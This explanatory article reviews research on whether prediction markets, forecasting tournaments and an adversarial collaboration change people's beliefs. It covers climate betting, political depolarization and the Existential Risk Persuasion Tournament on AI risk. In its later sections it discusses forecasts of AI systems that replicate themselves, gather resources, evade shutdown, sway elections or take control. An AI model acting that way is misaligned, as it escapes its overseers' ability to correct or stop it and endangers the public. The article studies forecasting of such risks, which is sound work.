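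Learning is another possible explanation, but the data only partly support it. Climate bettors who won more also learned more, yet they did not become noticeably more concerned than those who won less. Some of the rise in concern may have come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Climate bettors answered the same questions about global warming before and after five weeks of betting on it, so they could guess what those answers were, while sports bettors had less reason to guess. The study also had no group that saw the same graphs and outcomes without betting, so it can't show whether making a prediction adds anything to reading about the result.

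The exclusions are another weakness. About a third of the participants dropped out or bet too little to count (32% of the climate group and 36% of the sports group). The rates are similar, and the researchers found the remaining groups comparable on the characteristics they had measured, but different kinds of people may have left each group. A skeptic who resents daily messages about the climate might quit the climate market but keep betting on baseball. Even if the same kinds of people left both groups, the average effect of offering someone a place in the market would be about two-thirds of the reported effect, assuming that betting did nothing for those excluded. Even the remaining participants placed an average of only 15.6 bets out of a possible 35, barely above the minimum of 15.

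Nobody knows whether the change lasted. The second survey went out two days after the last bet settled, and the researchers did not report a later one. In Kim's health-insurance experiment, most of the change in attitudes had faded after eighty days, and there is no particular reason to expect a gain of 0.12 points to last longer. The survey may also have understated the effect of betting, because record heat in Europe dominated the news during the first survey and may have raised concern before the betting began.

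The researchers report only these two studies of this kind, and the second did not reproduce the main pattern of the first. Cerf and colleagues call their work an initial feasibility test and ask others to repeat it on a larger scale over a longer period. They also suggest that small effects add up when millions of people bet, but this is true only if people who join a real market resemble volunteers whom researchers paid to join and gave $20.

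### Forecasting tournaments and political moderation

Tournaments take much more effort than a daily bet. From 2011 to 2015, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies sponsored a series of tournaments with more than 500 questions on subjects such as the Russian presidency and oil prices. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its thousands of volunteers gave probabilities and received Brier scores. Each year the team picked its most accurate 2% and called them superforecasters. They remained accurate in later years, so their success was not mainly luck. The word now refers to people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, usually on questions that resolve within about a year.

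Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, suspected that these contests could also calm political quarrels. If one camp's probabilities are clearly worse than the other's, its members must either admit their mistakes or play them down, which gets harder if they keep losing. Like Caplan, they thought the prospect of being proved wrong would make people more careful about what they claim.

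A year later, Tetlock went further in a *New York Times* article that *Tetlock on the power of precise predictions to counter political polarization* quotes at length. He reported that he and his collaborators had already observed a depolarizing effect in their tournaments. Forecasters who could see their competitors' predictions were less overconfident and less inclined to make bold predictions that suited their ideology. But this finding is about their forecasts, and someone can give careful probabilities about Iranian uranium while remaining as partisan as ever about the nuclear deal.

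*Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018) describes a later study of political attitudes by Mellers, Tetlock and the psychologist Hal Arkes. They randomly assigned volunteers either to forecast American politics in a tournament lasting many months or to a control group that made no forecasts. Forecasters predicted, for example, whether President Trump would announce within his first 100 days that the United States was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. By the end, the forecasters held more moderate views on a range of policies than the control group, and they assumed less often that the other side was full of extremists.

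Harford gives the direction of these differences but not their size. The same is true of the summary by Good Judgment, the forecasting company that grew out of the project.

Good Judgment says that participants "who actively engaged" in forecasting were less polarized than non-forecasters, and that wording also raises a question about selection. Random assignment makes two groups comparable only if the researchers compare everyone they assigned. If they compare only the active forecasters with the control group, the difference may reflect who had the patience to continue.

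Suppose a forecasting group and a control group are each half moderates, with an average extremity of 2 on some scale, and half firm partisans, with an average of 4. Forecasting bores or irritates the partisans more, so 80% of the moderates keep going but only 40% of the partisans do. The remaining forecasters average 2.67, while the control group averages 3 if everyone in it answers the final survey. The forecasters look a third of a point more moderate, although nobody has changed their mind. Measuring attitudes at the start would reveal that the difference came from dropout.

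The worry is realistic because persistence and open-mindedness go together in these tournaments. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report that better forecasters scored higher on a test of willingness to look for evidence against their own beliefs, worked harder and persisted longer. The most useful behavioral sign of accuracy was how often forecasters revised their forecasts.

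Random assignment also cannot make volunteers typical of the public. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, 83% of the volunteers in the earlier tournaments were male and 57% had postgraduate training. The later study had different participants, but it also needed people willing to forecast politics for months, so the most stubborn partisans may never have signed up.

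The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization*, groups tournaments with other exercises that make people humbler, such as considering another perspective or trying to explain in detail how something works. Harford's example is a flush toilet, which most people think they understand until they have to explain it. Asking people to explain how a health-care law works has a similar effect on their politics. None of these other exercises depends on finding out who was right. If they are a good guide, forecasting moderates people more by making them think through how they might be wrong than by scoring them.

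Moderating people's views is different from persuading them with a track record. When one side's predictions come true and the other's fail, the side that was wrong should move toward the side that was right, which should hold its view or grow more confident. When a group depolarizes, everyone moves toward the middle. This makes a skeptic who gives a true claim a 2% chance more accurate, but it makes someone who rightly gives it 95% less accurate.

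### Humility and other people's forecasts

The same research group next studied why tournaments make people more open-minded. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the work, lists accountability, feedback on performance and exposure to opponents' views as possible causes. The researchers ran a three-year tournament on human welfare, with one contest for experts and superforecasters and another for ordinary people.

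*Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (Chen, 2023), an undergraduate thesis that Tetlock co-supervised, analyzes the first year of the ordinary people's contest. The 518 participants made forecasts on topics including carbon dioxide levels, American poverty and the number of armed conflicts. Each then saw the forecasts and reasoning of five fictional teammates and could revise their own forecasts. Chen adapted the teammates' answers from real experts' responses, showing half the participants five answers that were similar to one another and the rest five that differed.

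People rarely changed their forecasts. Those who saw similar opinions revised 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who saw diverse ones, and neither group became significantly more accurate. After the contest, participants who had seen diverse opinions rated conservatives 40 on a 100-point warmth scale, compared with 46 in the other group. They also rated liberals and moderates lower, but those differences were small and could be due to chance. Chen did not have ratings from before the contest, so it is unclear whether similar opinions made people warmer or diverse opinions made them colder.

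This is weak evidence about meeting political opponents, because Chen's diverse teammates offered different reasons, not different party loyalties, and the exercise took less than 90 minutes. But *Predicting progress*, which covers a three-year tournament with 520 people on the same kinds of question, also found that seeing diverse peer forecasts did not improve accuracy. Intellectual humility, the recognition that one's knowledge has limits, predicted accuracy, while political ideology predicted little. Humble participants revised their forecasts more often and judged their own uncertainty better.

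These results show that humble people forecast well, whereas the hope behind tournaments was that forecasting would make people humble. *Intellectual humility and probabilistic belief*, a study from a different group, found that people who tended to think in probabilities were no humbler in general than people who did not. But individuals were humbler about the political and moral beliefs they held as probabilities than about those they held as certainties. If asking for a probability causes any humility, then, it may be limited to the subject of the question. That would be enough to make skeptics humbler about the disputed claim if their forecasts concern the claim itself.

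Other people's forecasts helped considerably in an earlier climate experiment. In 2018 Douglas Guilbeault, Joshua Becker and Damon Centola published a study of 2,400 Democrats and Republicans who looked at a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice and predicted how much ice there would be in 2025. The ice had declined over decades but increased in the last year on the graph, so a reader who focused on that year could conclude that it was growing. About 40% of conservatives and 26% of liberals initially got the direction of the trend wrong.

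Some participants then saw the estimates of others in a politically mixed online group and could revise their own. By the end, 88% of the conservatives and 86% of the liberals had the direction right. People who had extra time to think but saw nobody else's answers remained polarized. Participants learned less when the researchers showed them the parties' logos or the political leanings of the other group members. As in the blap experiments, people used equally good information less well when they were thinking about whose side it came from.

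Guilbeault and colleagues did not score those predictions during the experiment because 2025 was seven years away. Participants learned to read a trend correctly, but not that someone they distrusted had predicted it.

### The climate models' record

Climate scientists do have such a record. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather, who had won several dinners from Joe Bastardi, worked with three colleagues to compare 17 projections of global temperature with what happened after their publication. The projections came from models published between 1970 and 2007, and ten were consistent with the warming that followed.

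Most of the other projections were off because the modelers had guessed wrong about future changes in greenhouse gases and other influences, which a climate model needs to calculate warming. James Hansen's 1988 projections overestimated the rate of warming partly because he assumed more methane and other industrial gases than people went on to emit. After Hausfather and his colleagues allowed for such differences, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

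This adjustment is a belief-system defense, the familiar plea that other things did not stay equal, but it is a legitimate one. Scientists can measure how much gas entered the atmosphere, so the modelers' excuse can be checked, and a forecast of temperature given emissions is the conditional kind that Cochrane defended. The same check can also show that a model's projection matched the temperature only because two errors canceled out.

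How much this record should move a skeptic depends heavily on whether she accepts the adjustment. Suppose she gives the models a 2% chance of being basically right, and each projection has a 0.7 chance of matching the observations if they are right and a 0.3 chance if they are not. Ten successes and seven failures then give a likelihood ratio of about 13 and raise her probability to 21%. Fourteen successes and three failures give a ratio of about 11,000 and raise it above 99%. Neither figure is realistic, because the projections cover overlapping decades and share much of their physics, so they amount to a few independent tests at most. She might also reply that extending the recent trend would have predicted much of the warming. That reply has some force for the later models but little for those from the early 1970s, when the temperature had not risen in the preceding decades.

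No study seems to have directly tested whether skeptics would accept the record if someone showed it to them. In their review of earlier attempts to change minds about the climate, Cerf and colleagues describe work that told people about the scientific consensus, tried to defuse partisan conflict or appealed to social norms. They mention no experiment that showed skeptics old forecasts beside the temperatures that followed.

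The nearest evidence comes from experiments on other subjects. Zhang and Rand told partisans in one sentence that the other side had judged news better, and opinions of that side improved by 19 percentage points. That was a much larger response than the climate bettors' 0.12 points out of seven, but the partisans were rating the other side's skill, whereas the bettors were answering questions about global warming itself. The bettors did follow the results when choosing what to predict next. No experiment has compared being shown a record, which takes a minute, with making one, which takes weeks, for the same people and the same claim.

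Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask skeptics how likely each old projection was to come true if the models were wrong, then show some of them the outcomes, have others bet on the outcomes before seeing them, and do neither with a third group. They could use the skeptics' own probabilities to calculate how much they should change their minds, as Tetlock did with his experts. They would also need to show believers the projections that overestimated warming, to test whether they accept the modelers' explanation more readily than Bastardi's.

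## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, brought together 80 superforecasters, who had proven records, and 89 experts who disagreed with them. Participants estimated the chances that nuclear war, disease or artificial intelligence would kill much of humanity by 2100, and tried to persuade one another. The economist Ezra Karger led the research, and Tetlock worked on the tournament.

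Most of the superforecasters were AI-risk skeptics, who thought a catastrophe caused by AI very unlikely. Many of the experts were AI-concerned, meaning they gave such a catastrophe a substantial probability. So the skeptics had the track record, and the superforecasters had a reputation for accuracy to protect. Some of the people who disagreed with them had built careers on studying the danger. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement.

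The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions about elections, prices and protests. In the intelligence agencies' tournament, the Good Judgment Project's best methods of combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues report. But the questions in such tournaments looked ahead a few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting Forecaster Accuracy*, so nobody had a record of forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

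### Four stages and the prizes

Karger describes the design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first gave forecasts and their reasons in private. They then joined online teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged the two kinds of team, so that each side had to answer the other's arguments, and asked for forecasts again. Finally, every team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

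Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, and each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organizers also set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, which they would pay by a rule that, like the Brier score, rewards people for stating the probability they believe.

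A bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate anyone, and no one could collect one for correctly predicting extinction. Survival would also be weak evidence of who had been right. A person who gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction thought survival 97% likely, compared with 99.6% for one who gave it a 0.38% chance. If humanity is still here in 2100, the likelihood ratio between them will be only about 1.03.

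### Paying now for forecasts about 2100

The organizers got around this with reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other people's answers. For each long-run question, participants gave their own belief, which earned them nothing. They also predicted the superforecasters' answer and the experts' answer. The organizers could check those predictions as soon as the answers came in.

The method relies on the other group being good at finding the truth. If you think the superforecasters are well informed and careful, your best guess at their answer should be close to your best guess at the truth, and you have a reason to work it out properly. Karger and his collaborators had tested this on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers would soon be known. They paid 500 people for accuracy and another 500 for matching the superforecasters, and gave the other 500 no incentive.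 The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third.

That experiment used the kind of question on which superforecasters have a good record. Using the method for 2100 assumes that they can also forecast that far ahead, a skill nobody has measured. The method can also pay people to hide what they believe. An expert who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, but expects the superforecasters to say 1%, earns the most by predicting 1%. Only her unpaid answer records the 10%, which is one reason the organizers mostly reported the unpaid answers.

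The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This could happen without better judgment, though AI-risk skeptics might take it as a sign of that. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own estimate is 0.4% will predict the superforecasters' 0.38% almost exactly, while someone at 20% will be far off. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting one another, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Many of the superforecasters had been discussing forecasts together for years.

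### What the two groups expected

The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The table gives each group's median estimate for 2100. In the rows for a single cause, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
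| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about the same |

The last row suggests that the experts did not simply exaggerate everything. The two sides agreed about events with a long past record and disagreed about things that had never happened.

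Estimates of probabilities this small depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. The organizers put the same questions to several hundred members of the public, who gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction, between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. When the organizers then showed them the known odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, the median fell to one in 30 million. Karger found in later work that some people chose the lowest figure on offer, so the second estimate may be no better than the first. Nobody has repeated the test on the experts or the superforecasters. They think about probabilities more often, so their answers would probably change less, but the eightfold gap between their estimates is tiny beside the 600,000-fold drop in the public's.

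Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had "materially moved the other's views". The largest shift they describe was in forecasts of extinction from AI. The AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%, narrowing the gap from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6.

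If the two groups had treated each other as equally reliable and met in the middle on the odds scale, both would have ended near 1.8%. The experts moved more than halfway to that point, while the superforecasters moved slightly away from it. Taken at face value, this means that only the group without the forecasting record gave ground.

The fall in the experts' median may not mean that they changed their minds, because 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts left first, that alone would lower the median. Karger considers the dropout a serious problem for measuring change, though he suspects that those who left would not have changed their views much anyway. He also notes that AI safety was getting more attention in the news at the time, which may have reassured some experts.

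### Why so few minds changed

Karger and colleagues think participants' views failed to converge because the outcome was so far in the future. If participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, four months of argument should have brought their views closer together. People who instead look for evidence that confirms their view will do so more freely when they can't soon be proved wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

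Both findings fit the explanation, but they also fit others. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s, after decades of fast growth, has no reason to make unusual predictions about 2024. Karger makes a similar point when he says that a flat line is very hard to tell from an exponential curve near its start. Overestimating how many people share your worry is a common mistake and doesn't require a motive. Distance can't be the whole explanation either, since the hedgehogs in Tetlock's earlier work changed their views only about a fifth as much as they had promised after the outcomes were known.

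The experts also had a good reason to discount the superforecasters' record. Karger says that most evidence on forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Doing well on those shows little about whether a person can tell 3% from 0.38%. If the experts gave each of a series of unrelated events a 3% chance and the superforecasters gave each 0.38%, about 87 in a row would have to fail to occur before the evidence favored the superforecasters by ten to one. Past tournaments did not come close to providing a test of that kind.

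The counterargument is that general forecasting skill should carry over to AI risk. Estimating the chance of extinction from AI requires predicting how governments, armies and regulators would respond, and machine learning specialists have no special knowledge of that. Superforecasters have practice with such questions, and with noticing when a dramatic story goes beyond the evidence. Karger thinks that anyone who believes AI is changing the world too fast for past patterns to hold should lean toward the experts, and that anyone who doubts this can lean toward the superforecasters.

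*Superforecasting the premises* describes a similar unresolved disagreement outside the tournament. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had written a report on the danger of power-seeking AI systems, had superforecasters review his argument step by step. He still disagreed with them, compared himself to the tournament's experts, and said that how much he should change his view was an interesting question.

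Participants gave a more mundane explanation, that they had not argued very well. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions and had died down after a couple of weeks. Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled spending 90 minutes on one forecast and waiting more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten the subject. Most of his dozen or so teammates were anonymous. Karger, who read the discussions, thought some exchanges were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

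He gives an example of how an argument could stall. An expert would say that a forecast came from the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and neither had anything to add. On other questions, someone would point out a fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate would revise their forecast.

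McCluskey met many superforecasters who thought recent progress in AI was the same hype that had led to disappointment before. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His one clear success was with a person who believed that no machine could understand cause and effect. McCluskey told him about Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had turned causal reasoning into mathematics, and he began to think the problem was solvable. A participant from the other camp likewise complained that most of the AI-concerned had only a surface knowledge of machine learning.

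More time would probably not have resolved the disagreement. The organizers tested this the next year by having 22 people debate only AI, and Karger reports very little convergence there too. Part of the disagreement seems to be about more than AI, since participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Karger suspects that they see the world as fragile, a view that discussing language models would not change. Another possible explanation is that the risks are connected, for example because AI could help someone build a biological weapon.

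The tournament's designers had partly expected this problem. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, their proposal for this kind of contest, they wrote that debates about the distant future were likely to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh rival claims.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers (the 172 seems to include each date in a question separately). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. The institute highlights four results on AI progress. Three were scores on standard tests of AI systems, and the fourth was the gold-level result that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to these outcomes.

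| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups did badly. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' figures have a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' figures 0.82. Answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by 2024, and the experts expected $65 million. According to a 2023 leak, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $63 million to train.

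On clean energy, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy.

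The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock's experts had lost to such rules twenty years earlier. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

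The simple rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. More questions about AI would probably have favored the experts, and more questions about energy would probably have favored the superforecasters.

### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

The organizers also checked whether the more accurate participants had been more worried or less worried than others about long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate forecasters were about as divided over the risk from AI as inaccurate ones.

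The test can rule out a strong correlation between forecasting skill and low estimates of risk, but it could have missed a modest one. If the true correlation were 0.2 and luck accounted for half the variation in people's scores on 38 questions, the correlation in the data would shrink to about 0.14. With 169 participants, the margin of sampling error is roughly 0.15, so the organizers would fail to detect such a link about half the time.

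The result also reflects the choice of questions. Karger had already found that the participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar short-term forecasts. The questions that resolved were therefore poorly suited to settling the dispute about risk, though they were fair tests of who could predict AI progress.

### What each camp can claim

The AI-concerned can argue that the superforecasters' record did not carry over to AI. For each of the four AI results in the table, the experts' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, these likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in AI systems, so the fair figure may be closer to 4 than to 65. That is still a good reason to trust the experts more on the speed of AI progress.

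It gives much less support to the experts' view of the danger. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor generally, would arrive by 2070. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. So by his own earlier answer, a typical superforecaster who became certain that such AI was coming would have raised his estimate only to 1%. Perhaps he should now go somewhat higher, because AI that arrives much sooner than 2070 leaves less time to make it safe. But most of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do, which no test score had measured.

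AI-risk skeptics can still say that the superforecasters matched the experts on questions in the experts' own fields, and that the people who worried most had not proved to be better forecasters. But they can no longer say that superforecasters are the more accurate group and that others should defer to them. Those who doubted the danger mainly because they thought AI was overhyped have lost that argument, though nothing so far has weakened other reasons for doubt, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places.

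Hardly anyone in the tournament expected AI to cause a catastrophe before 2030, so the lack of one so far is almost no evidence for either camp.

### Whether anyone reconsidered

There is little sign that the participants changed their minds about the risk from AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute called a few of them back in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed public discussion of AI, and most kept their views. One AI-concerned participant wrote after the tournament results came out that he had raised his estimate of extinction from 22% to somewhere in the 30s, and that seeing everyone else's much lower figures had hardly affected him. The institute's comparison of accuracy and risk uses the estimates people gave in 2022. No published survey seems to have asked the same people again since the AI results came in, so it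 is unclear whether the superforecasters who gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance have changed their estimates of the risk.

Some people outside the tournament responded to the forecasts themselves. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He wrote that the study could have been designed to unsettle him, because it combined specialists with forecasters of the kind he usually trusts, and he lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. That cuts his odds by a third to a half, about as much as the AI experts' median moved. His estimate remained far above both groups', mainly because McCluskey's account had convinced him that the skeptics' arguments were poor. He added, half in jest, that the participants had refused to defer to one another and so could hardly object if he refused to defer to them.

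Alexander's reason for stopping is partly sound, since bad arguments weaken a forecast. But he heard about those arguments from a participant on his own side, and a skeptic who had read the complaints about the AI-concerned could have stopped for the same reason.

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy used each group's forecasts to calculate whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the new dangers it creates. The two sets of forecasts led to very different results. Karger calls running the analysis with both sets the most useful thing anyone can do with the numbers. He says the tournament didn't much affect his own strongly held beliefs about the risks.

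The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written at length about the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he doesn't, the result will be very weak evidence for the superforecasters' forecast, favoring it by 0.99 to 0.91.

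## The 2023 collaboration between AI-risk skeptics and the concerned

The 22 people who spent the spring of 2023 debating only AI wrote down which events would change their minds about AI risk, and by how much. Most of these events were possible by 2030. Tetlock had asked his political experts for the same kind of commitment, which opponents in public disputes almost never make.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the study an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents work together, often under a neutral umpire, to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

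### Two camps and eight weeks

The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject specialists. All 11 had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the 2022 tournament, where they stood out for good reasoning and a cooperative manner. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to give a catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Several of them had strong public records on short-range forecasts, so both groups included people with a track record.

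The participants argued for eight weeks on an online forum built for the project. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other camp, usually with a moderator. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. The institute paid them by the hour. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median skeptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. The odds implied by the concerned median were about 330 times those implied by the skeptical median at the start and about 210 times at the end.

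Little of this movement came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed this to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another went from 65% to 55% after the forum discussions because they gave more weight to scenarios in which AI takes control without killing everyone, which is hardly a step toward the skeptics' view. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, mostly by tiny amounts.

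One skeptic guessed that there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They realized that their forecast must already be too low, and multiplied it by ten, to 0.00001%. The number is extreme, but the logic is sound, because a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts a person might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

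### Measuring a crux

The organizers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four more polished questions. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The averaging rule then gave the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

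The researchers scored each question by its value of information, which is the amount a person expects to learn from the answer. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the crux, the formula is

value of information = P(*C*) × D(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*)),

where P(*U* | *C*) is the probability of catastrophe if the crux happens, and

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

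D measures how much a forecaster's logarithmic score improves when they replace an old probability *p* with a better one, *q*. The logarithmic score, an alternative to the Brier score, is the logarithm (here base 10) of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. The researchers chose it because it gives more weight to a move from 0.1% to 0.2% than to a move from 15% to 18%.

Suppose a woman gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks a certain event has a 25% chance of happening, and that it would raise her estimate to 50% if it happened and lower it to 10% if it did not. Her numbers are consistent, because 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. D is about 0.097 for the rise and 0.016 for the fall, so the value of information is

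0.25 × 0.097 + 0.75 × 0.016 ≈ 0.036.

The most informative question she could ask is whether the catastrophe will happen. The same formula gives the answer a value of 0.217, so her event is worth about 17% of that maximum.

Few of the real questions came close to that. Of those resolving by 2030, the best for the concerned group was worth 2.4% of the maximum to the median participant, and the best for the skeptics was worth 1.2%. Each person's own best question was worth more, at 5.3% for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic.

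Participants answered many questions that they did not expect to change their estimates of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a public collection of the study's data and code, includes the example of a skeptic with the alias Eve. She put the risk at 3% and thought there was a 15% chance that AI would play a large part in major cyberattacks by 2030, but her estimate of the risk would still be 3% if it did.

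### Why one question closes so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each question would narrow the disagreement within each of the 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. For 49 pairs, the best question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory.

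The researchers illustrate the result with a pair under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Blake thought METR had a 15% chance of finding these abilities, and would move to 0.22% if it did and 0.196% if it did not. Yael thought the chance was 31.5%, and would move to 30.5% if METR found them and 19.4% if it did not.

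If METR finds the abilities, the gap between the two widens to about 30 points, and if it does not, the gap shrinks to about 19. Almost all of this movement comes from changes in Yael's forecast. Using a compromise probability of 22% for a positive finding, the researchers expect the gap to close by about 1.2 points, or 5%. A plain average of the two gaps gives a reduction of 1.0 points, probably because the researchers used a logarithmic measure of disagreement to get 1.2.

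The expected narrowing of the gap between the two groups is small partly because of arithmetic. A person who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will rise above 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Confident people must therefore expect their estimates to stay roughly the same, however open-minded they are.

A surprise could still move the skeptics a lot. Blake would hardly react to a positive finding from METR, but the median skeptic, who gave it a 1% chance, would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. For a skeptic with exactly those numbers, the question is worth about 1.8% of the maximum, because they think there is a 99% chance of no such finding.

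The median concerned participant gave the same finding a 25% chance. When the researchers used the concerned group's probabilities to recalculate how much the skeptics would learn from the question, its value to the median skeptic rose about 120-fold, and it moved from the skeptics' eighth most informative question to their second. If the concerned participants are right about how likely the finding is, the skeptics are more likely to be surprised than they expect. Differences like this also give the two sides a good reason to bet against each other.

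Some of the concerned said they would take the finding as good news, because catching such abilities by 2030 would show that the tests work or would push governments to act in time. Others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer than they had believed, and one was unsure how the two effects would balance.

### What each camp said would persuade it

The table gives median answers for some of the events. "Risk" means the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median skeptic initially put it at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%. Figures in the same row may come from different people, so small differences from those starting points mean little.

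| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second killing 100,000 people or doing $10 billion of damage | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
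| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
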